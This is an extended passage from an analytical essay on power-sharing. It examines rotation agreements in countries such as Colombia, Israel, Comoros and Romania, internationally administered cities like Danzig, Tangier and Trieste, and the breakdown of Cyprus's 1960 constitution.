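Seven of these pacts led to the agreed handovers, although Lapid served only as a caretaker. Four collapsed before the second holder could take office. Comoros kept to its rotation for three handovers, and the handover under Ireland's second pact is not yet due.

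Open refusal to hand over, as in the legend of Thebes, is rare in these pacts. None of the four that failed ended with the first holder staying past an agreed date. They broke down earlier, or while the parties were negotiating the next government.

### Colombia's sixteen years

From the late 1940s, fighting between supporters of Colombia's Liberal and Conservative parties, known as La Violencia, killed around 200,000 people. General Gustavo Rojas Pinilla seized power in 1953 and had wide support at first, but then tried to stay on. In July 1956 the Liberal leader Alberto Lleras Camargo met the exiled Conservative Laureano Gómez in Benidorm, Spain, and they agreed to work together. Duque Daza (2021) argues that the party elites united both to end the violence and to defend their own power against Rojas.

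Rojas lost power in May 1957, and voters approved the parties' plan, the National Front, in a referendum that December. The two parties would alternate in the presidency and split the cabinet, Congress, departmental assemblies and town councils equally, as *The National Front, 1958–78* describes. Most laws needed a two-thirds majority in Congress, so neither party could pass them alone.

A Conservative was supposed to go first, but the Conservatives could not agree on a candidate. The parties therefore let Lleras Camargo begin and extended the pact from twelve to sixteen years, which gave each party two turns. Congress wrote the alternation into the constitution in 1959. Lleras Camargo handed over to a Conservative in 1962, and the presidency changed parties again in 1966 and 1970.

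Four-year turns are long compared with those in the invented example, but a party that gave up the presidency kept half the ministries. Neither party could use its turn to remove the other from the state, as both had done before 1953. The pact also ended gradually. Free competition for the presidency returned in 1974, but the parties kept sharing appointed posts equally until 1978, and after that the winner had to give the runner-up a fair share. So when the last Conservative president under the pact handed over to a Liberal, Alfonso López Michelsen, he did not have to risk his party's exclusion from power.

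The agreement shut out everyone else. Communists and other outsiders could run for Congress only on a Liberal or Conservative list, and only members of the party whose turn it was could run for president. In 1962 López Michelsen, then a dissident, ran in a Conservative turn, and none of his more than 600,000 votes counted.

By 1970 the greatest threat to the pact came from Rojas, who had returned to politics at the head of a movement called ANAPO. It was the Conservatives' turn, so all four candidates, including Rojas, were Conservatives. In the official results, Misael Pastrana won 1,625,025 votes and Rojas 1,561,468. Many of Rojas's supporters believed the government had stolen the election, and some helped found a guerrilla group, the 19th of April Movement, named after the date of the vote.

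Other guerrilla groups, including the FARC, had formed in the 1960s. Land disputes and the Cuban revolution were partly the reason, but so was the National Front, which gave the groups a good argument that elections were closed to them. *The National Front, 1958-74* credits the pact with a gradual decline in confrontation between the parties, and blames it for stalemate in government, voter apathy and factionalism. Duque Daza (2019), in *El Frente Nacional revisitado*, counts the fragmentation of both parties among the pact's unplanned effects. When a party knows in advance how many seats it will get, its politicians can gain seats only from one another.

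The National Front succeeded as a settlement between Liberals and Conservatives. Colombia remained at war for decades, but the two parties were no longer fighting each other.

### How Netanyahu avoided a handover

Israel's first rotation agreement, in 1984, was a political promise with no legal force, and Peres kept it. The 2020 agreement had much stronger legal protection but failed.

After three elections in a year had produced no stable majority, Netanyahu and Gantz agreed in April 2020 to form a joint government. Netanyahu would be prime minister until 17 November 2021, with Gantz as "alternate prime minister", and they would then exchange offices. Gantz had good reason to distrust Netanyahu, who was about to stand trial for corruption and wanted to remain in office. The parties therefore amended one of the Basic Laws, which serve as Israel's constitution, so that Netanyahu's term would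 expire automatically on the agreed date. The two blocs had equal voting power in the cabinet, and neither leader could dismiss the other's ministers without his consent.

Under the deal, if Netanyahu dissolved parliament to avoid the swap, Gantz would become prime minister until a new government took over. But this protection did not apply if parliament dissolved because it had failed to pass a budget.

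The coalition agreement called for a single budget covering 2020 and 2021. Netanyahu insisted on passing one for 2020 alone, which would have left him another chance to bring the government down over the 2021 budget before Gantz's turn. In August parliament postponed the budget deadline to 23 December. A bill to postpone it again failed by 49 votes to 47. A few of Gantz's own members voted against it because they no longer believed Netanyahu would hand over. Parliament dissolved automatically, and Netanyahu stayed on as prime minister.

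The failure hurt Gantz most. He had broken up his electoral alliance to join the government, and his former partner Lapid went into opposition. The Joint List of mainly Arab parties, whose 15 members had backed Gantz for prime minister, also went into opposition. Gantz's party won only eight seats in the March 2021 election.

Netanyahu did not keep the office for long either. As his opponents were forming a coalition in June 2021, he reportedly offered to resign at once and let Gantz be prime minister for three years, but Gantz refused. Because Netanyahu had broken his first promise to hand over, his second was worth almost nothing. This was a real penalty, but it came too late to save the original agreement.

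The coalition that replaced Netanyahu also planned a rotation. It lost its majority within a year, and Bennett handed over to Lapid when parliament dissolved, as their agreement provided. In May 2025 parliament repealed the alternation law, starting with the next parliament.

The comparison with 1984 suggests that legal detail matters less than what each side can do without the other. A law can end a prime minister's term on a given date, but it cannot easily make him keep the government together until then. Peres had little to gain from an early election and could not stay in government without Likud, Shamir's party. Netanyahu wrongly thought he could do better without Gantz.

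### Outside pressure and missing dates

Burundi's pact gave the first president no later turn in office, so by the reasoning of the invented example, only outside penalties would give him a reason to hand over. Pierre Buyoya, a Tutsi officer, had seized power in two coups, the second during a civil war that would kill about 300,000 people. Under a deal brokered by Nelson Mandela, he was to lead a transitional government for 18 months from November 2001 and then hand over to a Hutu. Neither transitional president could stand in the election that followed.

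Buyoya left on schedule, and his Hutu vice-president, Domitien Ndayizeye, replaced him. South African soldiers were protecting politicians who had returned from exile, the region's presidents were watching the deadline, and Burundi depended on aid and could not easily ignore its donors. But Tutsi officers still dominated the army, so Buyoya's side kept its main protection. It is hard to say whether foreign pressure would have been enough without that protection.

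The main Hutu rebel groups had not signed the original agreement, and they kept fighting. One of them joined the government in late 2003 and won the 2005 elections, so both parties that had taken turns in the presidency lost it to a group outside the agreement.

In Malaysia, the problem was that the agreement set no date for the handover. Before the 2018 election, an opposition alliance chose Mahathir, then 92, as its candidate for prime minister and promised that Anwar, his former deputy and long-time enemy, who was then in prison, would succeed him. The alliance won, the king pardoned Anwar, and Mahathir kept saying he would step down but did not commit to a date. In February 2020 the alliance's leaders agreed to let him decide when to go. Within days, his own party left the alliance, Mahathir resigned, and Muhyiddin Yassin, from the same party, became prime minister. Anwar became prime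 minister in November 2022, after another election.

Because they had not agreed on a date, Mahathir could delay for nearly two years without clearly breaking his word, and Anwar's opponents had time to organize. Even so, a date would not have stopped members of parliament from changing sides.

### When the party in waiting walks out

In Romania, the party waiting for its turn broke the pact, whereas in the invented example only the first holder has a reason to cheat.

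Romania's Liberals and Social Democrats completed one rotation in 2023. Under their 2025 agreement, which included two other parties, the Liberal Ilie Bolojan was to govern until April 2027, followed by a Social Democrat. The Social Democrats quarrelled with him over spending cuts and left the coalition in April 2026. In May they joined with the hard-right opposition to bring down his government, according to Romania Insider's *Romanian Social Democrat leader backs government rotation agreement* (2026).

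Politicians then proposed rotating again, but disagreed about who should go first. In June the small party REPER suggested that the pro-reform parties go first and the Social Democrats second, as Agerpres' *REPER* (2026) reports. A few days later the Social Democrats' leader, Sorin Grindeanu, accepted rotation on condition that his party went first.

Both sides insisted on going first, probably because they doubted that a second turn would ever come, and the events of May had given them reason to. Otherwise, going second would have been a small disadvantage at most. About two and a half years of the parliamentary term remained, enough for two turns of roughly fifteen months. If each year is worth nine-tenths of the year before, the second turn would be worth about 88 per cent as much as the first, and its holder would also be in office at the next election.

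In the end neither side's leader took the office. In October parliament approved a minority government under Luca Niculescu, an independent diplomat. Euronews' *Romanian PM and cabinet sworn in ending months of political deadlock* (2026) quotes warnings that the calm may not last. The Liberals decided to vote for the new government and then go into opposition. Ionita (2026), in *Un guvern PSD, cu opoziția cumpărată la preț de Black Friday*, nonetheless regards the government as Social Democratic.

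Bulgaria's pact broke down even though the first holder kept his promise. Denkov resigned in March 2024 after nine months, as agreed. But parliament had to approve a new cabinet, and his reformist alliance and Gabriel's party, GERB, could not agree on its members or on the terms for continuing. The country held an election in June. Similarly, in Turkey in 1997, Necmettin Erbakan resigned so that his coalition partner Tansu Çiller could take over, but the president appointed one of her rivals instead. Whoever controls the next appointment can keep the second holder out even after the first resigns.

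Ireland has avoided this so far. Martin's party, Fianna Fáil, and its old rival Fine Gael both refuse to govern with Sinn Féin, which leaves each with few other partners. Martin handed over to Varadkar in December 2022 and became *taoiseach*, or prime minister, again in January 2025 under a new pact. *After Fine Gael’s 15 years in Government* (The Irish Times, 2026) noted in November 2026 that Harris, now Fine Gael's leader, was a year away from taking over. *Taoiseach insists he will contest next general election* (Burne, 2026) reported that Martin surprised some people that month by saying twice in a week that he would "fulfil his mandate as Taoiseach". He was answering doubts about his own future, and his words are compatible with leaving on the agreed date.

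The two Irish pacts also work rather like a rotation in which a former holder can get another turn. Martin regained the office just over two years after giving it up, which he could hardly have done if he had refused to hand it over to Varadkar.

### Longer turns in Comoros, short ones in Bosnia

Comoros, a state of three main islands in the Indian Ocean, adopted rotation after one of them, Anjouan, tried to secede in 1997. Under the 2001 constitution, the islands took four-year turns holding the presidency. Voters on the island whose turn it was narrowed the field to three candidates, and the whole country then chose among them. This gave candidates a reason to seek support on the other islands.

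Azali Assoumani, from Grande Comore, handed over to Ahmed Abdallah Sambi of Anjouan in 2006. Sambi extended his term through a referendum. He stepped down in May 2011, a year late, after protests on Mohéli, the smallest island, and mediation by the African Union. Azali won back the presidency in 2016, when it was Grande Comore's turn again.

Anjouan's turn was due in 2021. But in July 2018 Azali held a referendum that allowed a president to serve two consecutive five-year terms. The opposition boycotted it. He won an early election in 2019 and another in January 2024, for a term that runs to 2029. Sambi, his most prominent opponent, received a life sentence for treason in 2022. Formally, the presidency still rotates, but a turn can now last ten years instead of five.

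Doubling the length of each turn makes the next handover harder, because with three claimants a side that leaves has to wait through two other turns before it returns. In the invented example, its future turns are worth 0.18 when each lasts five years and 0.08 when each lasts ten. Anjouan will need some way other than the promise of future turns to make Grande Comore leave in 2029.

Bosnia's turns are the shortest of the thirteen, and its rotation has lasted longest. The constitution agreed at Dayton in 1995 created a presidency of one Bosniak, one Croat and one Serb. Since 1998 they have chaired it in eight-month turns, with about forty handovers. None led to a serious dispute, but the chair has little power. The other two members keep full votes, and a member who considers a decision harmful to a vital interest can ask an assembly of his own side to block it. Foreign officials with power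 to dismiss politicians have also supervised the country throughout.

Bosnia is therefore weak evidence on whether rivals would hand real power to one another every eight months. It does show how firmly a rotation can fix who is allowed a turn. Jews, Roma and anyone else who does not identify with one of the three peoples cannot stand for the presidency. In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights ruled this discriminatory, in a case brought by Dervo Sejdić, who is Roma, and Jakob Finci, who is Jewish, but Bosnia has not changed the rule.

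### Taking turns in the laboratory

Experiments let researchers watch people start taking turns without a constitution, a coalition or foreign troops. In *Learning, Teaching, and Turn Taking in the Repeated Assignment Game* (2013), the economists Timothy Cason, Sau-Him Paul Lau and Vai-Lam Mui had pairs of participants compete repeatedly for a shared resource. The game is like two people choosing between a good fishing spot and a poor one.

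Suppose the good spot yields 10 fish and the poor one 4, and two people at the same spot share the catch. If both go to the good spot every day, each gets 5. If they take turns there, each gets 7 on average. Someone whose turn it is to take the poor spot can gain one fish by going to the good one instead, but if this permanently ends the turn-taking, the loss soon outweighs the gain. With these numbers, taking turns is worthwhile as long as there is at least a one-in-five chance of another day.

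Participants in the experiment did not know which round would be the last, and no two people met again after their game ended. Pairs often took turns, whether the conflict between them was mild or sharper. People who had successfully taken turns with one partner were more likely to do so with the next. They also tended to act as teachers, accepting the worse outcome first in the hope that the new partner would respond. Teaching was more common when the conflict was mild, since the teacher then gave up less and could expect to gain more.

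The ability to take turns appears early. In *One for You, One for Me* (2016), the psychologist Alicia Melis and colleagues gave pairs of children a task that required both to cooperate but rewarded only one each time. Five-year-olds readily took turns getting the reward. Younger children were worse at it, and pairs of chimpanzees did not manage it.

People do not always choose to alternate. Todd Kaplan and Bradley Ruffle's *Which Way to Cooperate* (2012) studied a game in which each player privately learned how much the prize was worth to them in that round. Players who cooperated tended to alternate when the prize's value varied little. When it varied a lot, they did better by trying for the prize only when they valued it highly. A fixed order is easy to check, but it can give the prize to a player who hardly wants it in that round.

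These results support the view that rivals can take turns without an enforcer when the game is likely to continue. They are weaker evidence about political office, because a participant who grabs the prize out of turn is no stronger in the next round. A president can use his turn to change the constitution and imprison a former president, as Azali did.

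## Can an outside body hold a contested city? Danzig, Tangier and Trieste

Rivals can avoid a repeat of what Azali did in Comoros if none of them controls what they are disputing. The victors tried this in Danzig after the First World War and in Trieste after the Second, each a port that two neighbouring states wanted. Between the wars, France, Spain and Britain did something similar in Tangier.

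In March 1949, while the United Nations was planning an international Jerusalem, its officials compared the rules of these cities in the UN Conciliation Commission for Palestine's *Synopsis of Constitution of the Free City of Danzig*. What happened in practice was sometimes very different from the rules:

| | Danzig, 1920–39 | Tangier, 1925–56 | Trieste, 1947–54 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty | A free city under League of Nations protection | The sultan of Morocco | Italy's ended in 1947, and no working state replaced it |
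| Government | Elected assembly and senate, with a League commissioner | Foreign consuls, an administrator and an appointed assembly | British and American officers in Zone A, Yugoslav officers in Zone B |
| Police | The city's own, with Polish troops in reserve | 250 Moroccan gendarmes under Spanish and French officers | Separate forces in each zone |
| What the claimants kept | Poland had customs, railway and port rights; Germany had none | France and Spain had the most seats and shared command of the police | Yugoslavia held Zone B; Italy gained influence in Zone A |
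| End | Germany annexed it | Morocco took it back | Italy and Yugoslavia divided it |

### A German city with a Polish port

Most of Danzig's people were German. During the 1919 peace talks they held mass protests and invoked President Woodrow Wilson's principle of self-determination, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Versailler Vertrag, Art. 100-108*. Poland also invoked Wilson, who had promised it a seaport. The Allies told Germany they were taking the city from it because they saw no other way to give Poland safe access to the sea.

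The Free City was established on 15 November 1920, with about 400,000 people. Its voters elected an assembly, and a senate ran the administration. The League guaranteed the constitution and appointed a High Commissioner, who ruled first on any dispute between Danzig and Poland. Either side could appeal the ruling to the League's Council. Poland ran the main railways and the city's foreign relations, and Danzig belonged to the Polish customs area. A board with equal numbers of Danzigers and Poles managed the port.

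The League promised to protect Danzig's territory and independence, but it had no army. According to the UN Conciliation Commission for Palestine's *Free City of Danzig*, which reprints the League's 1930 account, Poland would defend the city and restore order if the police could not. In an emergency the High Commissioner could call in Polish troops without asking the Council first. The city therefore relied on one of its claimants for protection, which is unlikely to have reassured many Danzigers.

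Danzig and Poland quarrelled about the port's police, its flag and Polish letter boxes. Until the end of 1927, Danzig came up at nearly every session of the League's Council. The League's account reports that no dispute had reached the Council since then, because the parties were negotiating directly. That was true when it was published, but the calm did not last, and the Permanent Court of International Justice gave four more opinions on Danzig between 1930 and 1935, according to the notes in the US State Department's *Section XI.—Free City of Danzig (Art. 100 to 108)*.

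Poland also built its own port at Gdynia, a few miles up the coast, and trade moved there. Danzigers lost business, and Poland no longer depended on the Free City for access to the sea, which the city had been created to provide.

In 1933 the Nazis won 38 of the assembly's 72 seats and took over the senate. They called another election in April 1935, hoping for the two-thirds majority they needed to change the constitution. Despite harassing their opponents, they won only 43 seats, five too few. They had already begun to bypass the constitution by decree. That December the Permanent Court found that two decrees, which let judges punish people according to "sound popular feeling", were unconstitutional.

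The League could report breaches but could do little to stop them. When the last High Commissioner arrived in 1937, nothing liberal remained in Danzig's constitution, according to the US State Department. He did get the senate to postpone its anti-Jewish laws from January to November 1938.

In October 1938 Germany asked for Danzig back and offered Poland a free port there. Poland refused, but proposed replacing the League's guarantee with a Polish-German agreement. By then neither country thought the League was much use. Germany invaded Poland on 1 September 1939 and annexed Danzig the same day.

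Better rules for Danzig would probably not have prevented the war. Hitler had told his generals in May that the city was not the real issue and he wanted living space in the east. The arrangement worked while Germany was too weak to challenge it. Suppose the Free City was worth 0.3 to Germany, since Germans ran it and Poland did not own it. If fighting costs Germany 0.1, as in the earlier examples, Germany will leave the city alone as long as its chance of winning is below 0.4. The Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men, and Hitler removed that limit. As Powell's theory predicts, the settlement broke down after one side quickly grew stronger.

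Danzig became Polish in 1945, and is now Gdańsk. Most of its Germans had fled by then or were soon expelled.

### Tangier's rotating consuls

France and Spain each had a protectorate over part of Morocco, and both wanted Tangier. Britain wanted to keep any strong power away from the shore opposite Gibraltar. In December 1923 the three signed a convention that made the city and its surroundings neutral. Italy, offended at being left out, joined on better terms in 1928.

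The revised text is in the UN Conciliation Commission for Palestine's *Statute of the Tangier Zone*. A Committee of Control, made up of the foreign powers' consuls, could veto laws that broke the statute. The consuls drew lots for its first president, and the post then passed each year to the next country in alphabetical order. In the 27-seat assembly, France and Spain had four seats each, Britain and Italy three each, and four other countries one each. Moroccans made up most of the population but had the remaining nine seats, which went to Muslims and Jews chosen by the sultan's representative, the *Mendoub*.

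The sultan remained sovereign, and the Mendoub governed the Moroccan residents directly. But the sultan was under French protection, and a French official supervised the Mendoub, so France had more influence than its four seats alone gave it. A standard legal textbook called the regime "a curious combination of a protectorate and a condominium".

The convention banned military bases and allowed 250 gendarmes, a number the Committee could change only by unanimous vote. A Spanish major commanded them with a French captain as his deputy, and France and Spain supplied equal numbers of officers. This shared command kept either country from using the police against the other, but with so small a force and no bases, Tangier could not resist an army.

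On 14 June 1940, the day German troops entered Paris, about 4,000 soldiers from Spanish Morocco occupied Tangier without a fight. Spain said it was protecting the city's neutrality. In November it abolished the Committee and the assembly. A journal summary, *Committee of Control of the International Zone of Tangier* (1947), describes how Spain also removed British employees and, in 1941, deposed the Mendoub. Britain could not send troops, but it obtained a promise that Spain would not fortify the city.

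Spain withdrew in October 1945, again without a fight, after the Allies had won the war and decided to restore the zone. The UK government (1946) published the Anglo-French agreement, which invited the United States and the Soviet Union to help run the zone. The Americans took part, but the Soviet Union soon lost interest.

Sultan Mohammed V called for a united, independent Morocco in a speech in Tangier in April 1947. When Morocco became independent in 1956, none of the powers tried to keep the zone. Morocco's foreign minister, Ahmed Balafrej, would negotiate with them over how the regime would end, but not over what would replace it. On 29 October the powers signed an agreement returning the zone to full Moroccan control. The city kept its special economic privileges until 1960.

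The return was easy partly because the foreign powers had never disputed who owned Tangier. Samuels contrasts this with Danzig and Trieste, where he says sovereignty was in abeyance, though in the same note he calls Danzig a separate state. Either way, no claimant waiting to take back either city had a right to it that all the others accepted.

### The governor who never came to Trieste

Trieste was a mainly Italian city with Slovene villages around it. Yugoslav troops reached it on 1 May 1945 and withdrew in June to a line agreed with the Western Allies. Italy's peace treaty, which took effect in September 1947, turned the city and a stretch of coast to the south into a Free Territory.

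The UN Conciliation Commission for Palestine's *Free Territory of Trieste* reproduces the terms. The UN Security Council would guarantee the territory's independence and appoint a governor, who could not be a citizen of Italy, Yugoslavia or the territory itself. An elected assembly would make the laws, but the governor could refer a law to the Security Council if he thought it broke the territory's statute. In an emergency he could take control of the police.

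The governor would have had little military force behind him. Britain, the United States and Yugoslavia could each keep up to 5,000 soldiers in the territory, but these would be at his disposal for only 90 days after he took office. They would then leave within 45 days unless he asked for some to stay. Each government could also refuse to let its troops join a particular operation.

In December 1946 the four powers agreed to do their utmost to choose a governor by the time the treaty took effect, as United Nations records show. They never agreed on one. The Soviet Union rejected a series of Western candidates. In March 1948, a few weeks before an Italian election that the communists might have won, the United States, Britain and France proposed giving the whole territory back to Italy. In 1949 the Soviet Union backed a Swiss officer whom Britain had earlier suggested, but by then the Western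 powers no longer wanted to appoint him. The appointment was still on the Security Council's agenda in late 1953.

Until a governor arrived, the treaty left the British and Americans running Zone A, which included the city, and Yugoslavia running Zone B to the south. This ensured that somebody governed Trieste, but it also meant that neither side lost anything by blocking an appointment. Accepting a governor would have required Yugoslavia to give up its zone and the West to give up the port.

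Each zone drifted towards one claimant. Yugoslavia absorbed Zone B, and by 1948 Zone A used Italian money and was in Italy's customs area. According to Samuels, the first two heads of Zone A's education department were an American and an Englishman, each with one Italian and one Slovene adviser. The Italian adviser then became head and abolished the Slovene adviser's post.

Samuels still admires the way Zone A gave local people a say, but his evidence is weak. Five of the nine members of the zone's administrative board came from a provincial council. In the same note, he says both that residents elected this council and that the zone's president, whom the Allies had appointed, chose its members.

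In October 1953 Britain and the United States announced that they would leave Zone A and hand it to Italy. Yugoslavia threatened to resist, and both neighbours moved troops to the border. In November police killed six people during pro-Italian riots in the city. The two Western powers then negotiated with Yugoslavia and Italy in turn, and on 5 October 1954 all four signed a memorandum in London. Italy took over most of Zone A, while Yugoslavia kept Zone B and gained a small strip of Zone A. The 1975 Treaty of Osimo made the division final.

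### The plan for an international Jerusalem

The United Nations plan of November 1947 to partition Palestine called for Jerusalem and nearby towns, including Bethlehem, to become a *corpus separatum*, or separate body, under UN administration and outside both the proposed Jewish and Arab states. About 100,000 Jews and slightly more Arabs lived there. The draft statute provided for an outside governor and a council of 18 Jewish members, 18 Arab members and four others. A special police force would guard the holy places.

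The Trusteeship Council, the UN body responsible for the plan, finished this draft in April 1948. By then Jews and Arabs were fighting for the city. Jewish leaders had accepted the partition plan, while Arab leaders had rejected it. The UN commission meant to carry out partition had asked for an armed force but had not received one. When the war ended, Israel held the west of Jerusalem, and Jordan held the east, including the Old City.

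The UN Conciliation Commission for Palestine's *Proposals for a Permanent International Regime for the Jerusalem Area* (1949) then offered a milder scheme. Jewish and Arab authorities would each run their own zone, and a UN commissioner would mainly look after the holy places. The General Assembly preferred the original idea. On 9 December 1949 it told the UN Trusteeship Council to complete the statute and put it into effect, according to the Council's minutes.

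The Council had no means of putting the text into effect. It sent the text to Israel and Jordan and asked for their full cooperation, according to its report to the United Nations General Assembly. Jordan did not reply, and Israel would accept UN authority only over the holy places. By then Israel had moved its parliament to Jerusalem, and Jordan annexed its half of the city in April 1950.

In the newspaper column *Tangier And Jerusalem*, Observer (1949) objected that the plan to internationalize Jerusalem would put more than 100,000 Israelis under a rule not their own. The column is openly partisan, but the difficulty was real, and the city's Arabs could have made the same complaint. Observer added that Israel did not oppose internationalizing the Old City, though Israel conceded little by this because Jordan held that area.

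Nobody ever applied the plan for an international Jerusalem, so we don't know whether it would have worked. But it does show why Danzig was easier to set up. The Allies could take Danzig from Germany because they had just defeated it, while the United Nations had won no war over Jerusalem and was asking two armies to leave.

### Too few soldiers or too few loyal residents

One explanation for these failures is that the guarantor had no force of its own. Examples are Tangier in 1940 and Memel, a Baltic port that France administered for the Allies after the First World War. Lithuanians seized Memel in January 1923, and within weeks the Allies agreed to let Lithuania have it, as Samuels relates.

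But Spain's departure from Tangier in 1945 suggests that an international city doesn't always need its own army. The powers behind the zone had plenty of soldiers elsewhere. The outcome depended on whether they could spare them and cared enough about the city to threaten to use them.

The other explanation is that residents had no loyalty to the arrangement. This helps explain Danzig, where the city's government was working for annexation by Germany six years before German troops attacked. Many of the Nazis' opponents in the assembly also thought of themselves as German and would have preferred to belong to a non-Nazi Germany, so opposing the Nazis did not necessarily mean supporting the Free City. A lack of loyalty doesn't explain Tangier's fall in 1940, because even the most devoted citizens could hardly have stopped the Spanish army.

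More soldiers would have been of limited use to the League in Danzig. With them it could have resisted a German invasion, or perhaps restored the constitution, but it would have been acting against a government that most voters had chosen. The Saar, a German region that the League governed directly from 1920, shows that force does little to win loyalty. In January 1935 an international force of about 3,300 men kept order there during a vote on the region's future, and about 90 per cent of voters chose to rejoin Germany.

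Lack of force therefore better explains the sudden seizures of Tangier and Memel, while lack of loyalty better explains the decay of Danzig from within. Neither is enough to explain what happened in Trieste, which had thousands of British and American soldiers but never got the government they were supposed to support. In Trieste, as in Jerusalem, those already in control had no good reason to leave.

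### Whether Trieste counts as a success

The dispute over Trieste turned out better than most of the other territorial disputes of 1945. Italy and Yugoslavia never went to war over the city, and the border they accepted in 1954 has held for more than seventy years, even after Yugoslavia broke up and Slovenia became Italy's neighbour there.

Delay probably helped settle the dispute over Trieste. In 1947 Yugoslavia was a close ally of the Soviet Union, and Trieste lay on the front line of the Cold War. Tito's quarrel with Stalin ended that alliance the following year. By 1954 the United States was giving aid to both Italy and Yugoslavia and had reason to want them reconciled. Foreign troops had meanwhile kept the Italian and Yugoslav armies apart.

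It is hard to credit internationalization for the Trieste settlement. The final border ran close to the line where the armies had stopped in June 1945, so the Free Territory did little except delay the outcome. That outcome was not peaceful for everyone, since tens of thousands of people, mostly Italians, left Zone B, some because they felt intimidated. Trieste is better evidence for partition under a long military occupation than for government by an outside body.

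The wording of the 1954 memorandum may have mattered as much as the boundary between the zones. It settled who would administer each zone but not who owned it, so Italian governments could tell voters that they had not given up Zone B. They continued to do so until 1975, by which time hardly anyone was prepared to fight for it.

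## Do guarantors make power-sharing hold? Cyprus from 1960

The outside powers in Cyprus had interests of their own, unlike the League of Nations in Danzig and the United Nations in Trieste, which had no territorial ambitions there. When the island became independent of Britain on 16 August 1960, Greece, Turkey and Britain agreed to guarantee a constitution under which Greek and Turkish Cypriots would govern together. The joint government broke down in a little over three years. In 1974 officers from Greece led a coup, and Turkey invaded.

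In Powell's theory, a guarantor can make a settlement last by penalizing whoever breaks it. But a guarantor can also make compromise less attractive, because a community that expects its protector to step in may hold out for more than it could win on its own.

Most Greek Cypriots had wanted *enosis*, or union with Greece, and some began an armed campaign for it against the British in 1955. Turkish Cypriot leaders responded by demanding partition. The settlement ruled out both. The prime ministers of Greece and Turkey agreed on its main terms in Zurich in February 1959, and Cypriot leaders accepted them in London eight days later.

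### Fixed shares and separate majorities

Galo Plaza, a former president of Ecuador, became the UN's mediator in Cyprus in 1964. Most of the figures below come from Plaza's *Report of the United Nations Mediator on Cyprus to the Secretary-General* (1965):

| | Greek Cypriots | Turkish Cypriots |
|---|---|---|
| Population in 1960 | 442,521 (77 per cent) | 104,350 (18 per cent) |
| Highest office | President | Vice-president |
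| Ministers | 7 | 3 |
| Seats in the House of Representatives | 35 | 15 |
| Civil service | 70 per cent | 30 per cent |
| Police and gendarmerie | 60 per cent, later 70 | 40 per cent, later 30 |
| Army of 2,000 | 60 per cent | 40 per cent |
| Supreme Constitutional Court, under a neutral president | 1 judge | 1 judge |

The president and the vice-president could each veto laws and decisions on foreign affairs, defence and security. A law on taxes, municipalities or elections needed a majority of each community's voting members, so eight Turkish Cypriot members could block a tax that the other 42 members supported. Each community also elected its own chamber to run its schools and religious affairs. Nobody could amend the constitution's basic articles.

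This was the power-sharing model that Lijphart recommended seventeen years later. It was weakest when the communities disagreed because, as Plaza points out, the constitutional court could interpret the text but could not settle a political difference.

### From a lapsed tax law to civil war

The constitution kept colonial tax laws in force only until the end of 1960. The House extended them for three months, but in March 1961 Turkish Cypriot members refused a further extension on the government's terms. They wanted to pressure the government, which had been slow to give Turkish Cypriots 30 per cent of civil service posts. A new income tax bill failed that December, and the communal chambers taxed their own communities instead.

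Plans for a Cypriot army stalled in October 1961. Most ministers wanted Greek and Turkish Cypriots to serve in the same units throughout the army. The vice-president, Fazıl Küçük, wanted separate companies and vetoed their plan. The president, Archbishop Makarios, then declined to create an army at all, while both communities built up secret armed groups.

The constitution also provided for separate Greek and Turkish municipalities in the five main towns, but Makarios and Küçük could not agree on their boundaries. At the end of 1962 the Greek Cypriot members refused to renew the law that had kept the separate municipalities going. The government put the towns under appointed boards, and the Turkish communal chamber passed its own law to preserve the Turkish municipalities.

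In April 1963 the constitutional court struck down both measures. Its German president, Ernst Forsthoff, voted with the Turkish Cypriot judge against the government and with the Greek Cypriot judge against the chamber. The rulings were even-handed, but they left the towns with no valid municipal law. Forsthoff resigned in May, and the court stopped working.

In Moresnet, the old law stayed in force whenever Prussia and its neighbour disagreed, but in Cyprus the tax and municipal laws expired, so a disagreement left no law in place. An expiring law favours the side that can better do without it. The Turkish Cypriots used this advantage in the dispute over taxes, and the Greek Cypriots in the dispute over the towns.

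On 30 November 1963 Makarios proposed thirteen amendments. They would have abolished the vetoes and the separate majorities, merged the municipalities and the courts, and gradually brought the quotas into line with the population. In return, Turkish Cypriots would have deputized for the president of the republic and the president of the House when they were away. Mallinson (2024) writes that the British Foreign Office encouraged Makarios, and that its high commissioner, Arthur Clark, thought the proposals reasonable. Britain, a guarantor, was therefore helping to rewrite the constitution it had promised to uphold. Turkey, another guarantor, rejected the amendments before the Turkish Cypriot leaders had formally replied.

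Fighting broke out in Nicosia on 21 December, after Greek Cypriot police stopped a group of Turkish Cypriots and shot two of them dead. More than 500 people died over the following months, about two-thirds of them Turkish Cypriots. Some 25,000 Turkish Cypriots fled to enclaves. UN peacekeepers arrived in March 1964.

Turkish Cypriots say the fighting drove their ministers and members of parliament from office, while Greek Cypriots say they walked out. Plaza thought the barricades across Nicosia would have kept them away whatever their motives. The remaining members of the House introduced conscription, merged the municipalities and reorganized the courts. Makarios thus got much of what he had proposed, without the Turkish Cypriots' consent.

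### Whose fault the breakdown was

Greek Cypriot leaders told Plaza that they had accepted the settlement under duress, because the alternative was partition. In *Suggested Measures for Facilitating the Smooth Functioning of the State*, Makarios (1963) recalled that he had objected to parts of it at the London conference. He argued that the settlement's unusual provisions conflicted with accepted democratic principles and created friction between the communities.

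In the Turkish Cypriot account, the constitution failed because Greek Cypriots never intended to honour it. The republic, it held, rested on two communities, not on a majority and a minority, and every important amendment removed a safeguard for the smaller one. Turkish Cypriot leaders saw the disputes over taxes, town government and the army as attempts to deny them rights they already had.

The figures partly support the Greek Cypriots. Turkish Cypriots were 18 per cent of the population but had 30 per cent of the civil service and 40 per cent of the army. Matching the quotas to the population would have cut their share of civil service posts by more than a third and their share of the army by more than half. But proportional shares would not have protected them once the vetoes were gone, because they would have lost any vote in which the communities disagreed.

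Turkish Cypriots also had good reason to suspect the amendments. In 1966 a Greek Cypriot newspaper published the Akritas plan, a secret document that had circulated among the men around the interior minister. The plan was to revise the constitution, then end the treaties and leave the way open for enosis, with armed men ready to put down resistance quickly. It is less clear how far Makarios had committed to it. Turkish Cypriots were arming too, and they made joint government harder by using their vote on taxes to win a dispute over jobs.

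Plaza declined to apportion blame. He called the 1960 arrangement a "constitutional oddity", thought events had made it impossible to restore, and argued against the geographical separation that Turkish Cypriot leaders now wanted. The Turkish side had less reason than the Greek side to trust his judgment. Government of Cyprus (1965) welcomed most of his findings, but Turkey refused to deal with him further.

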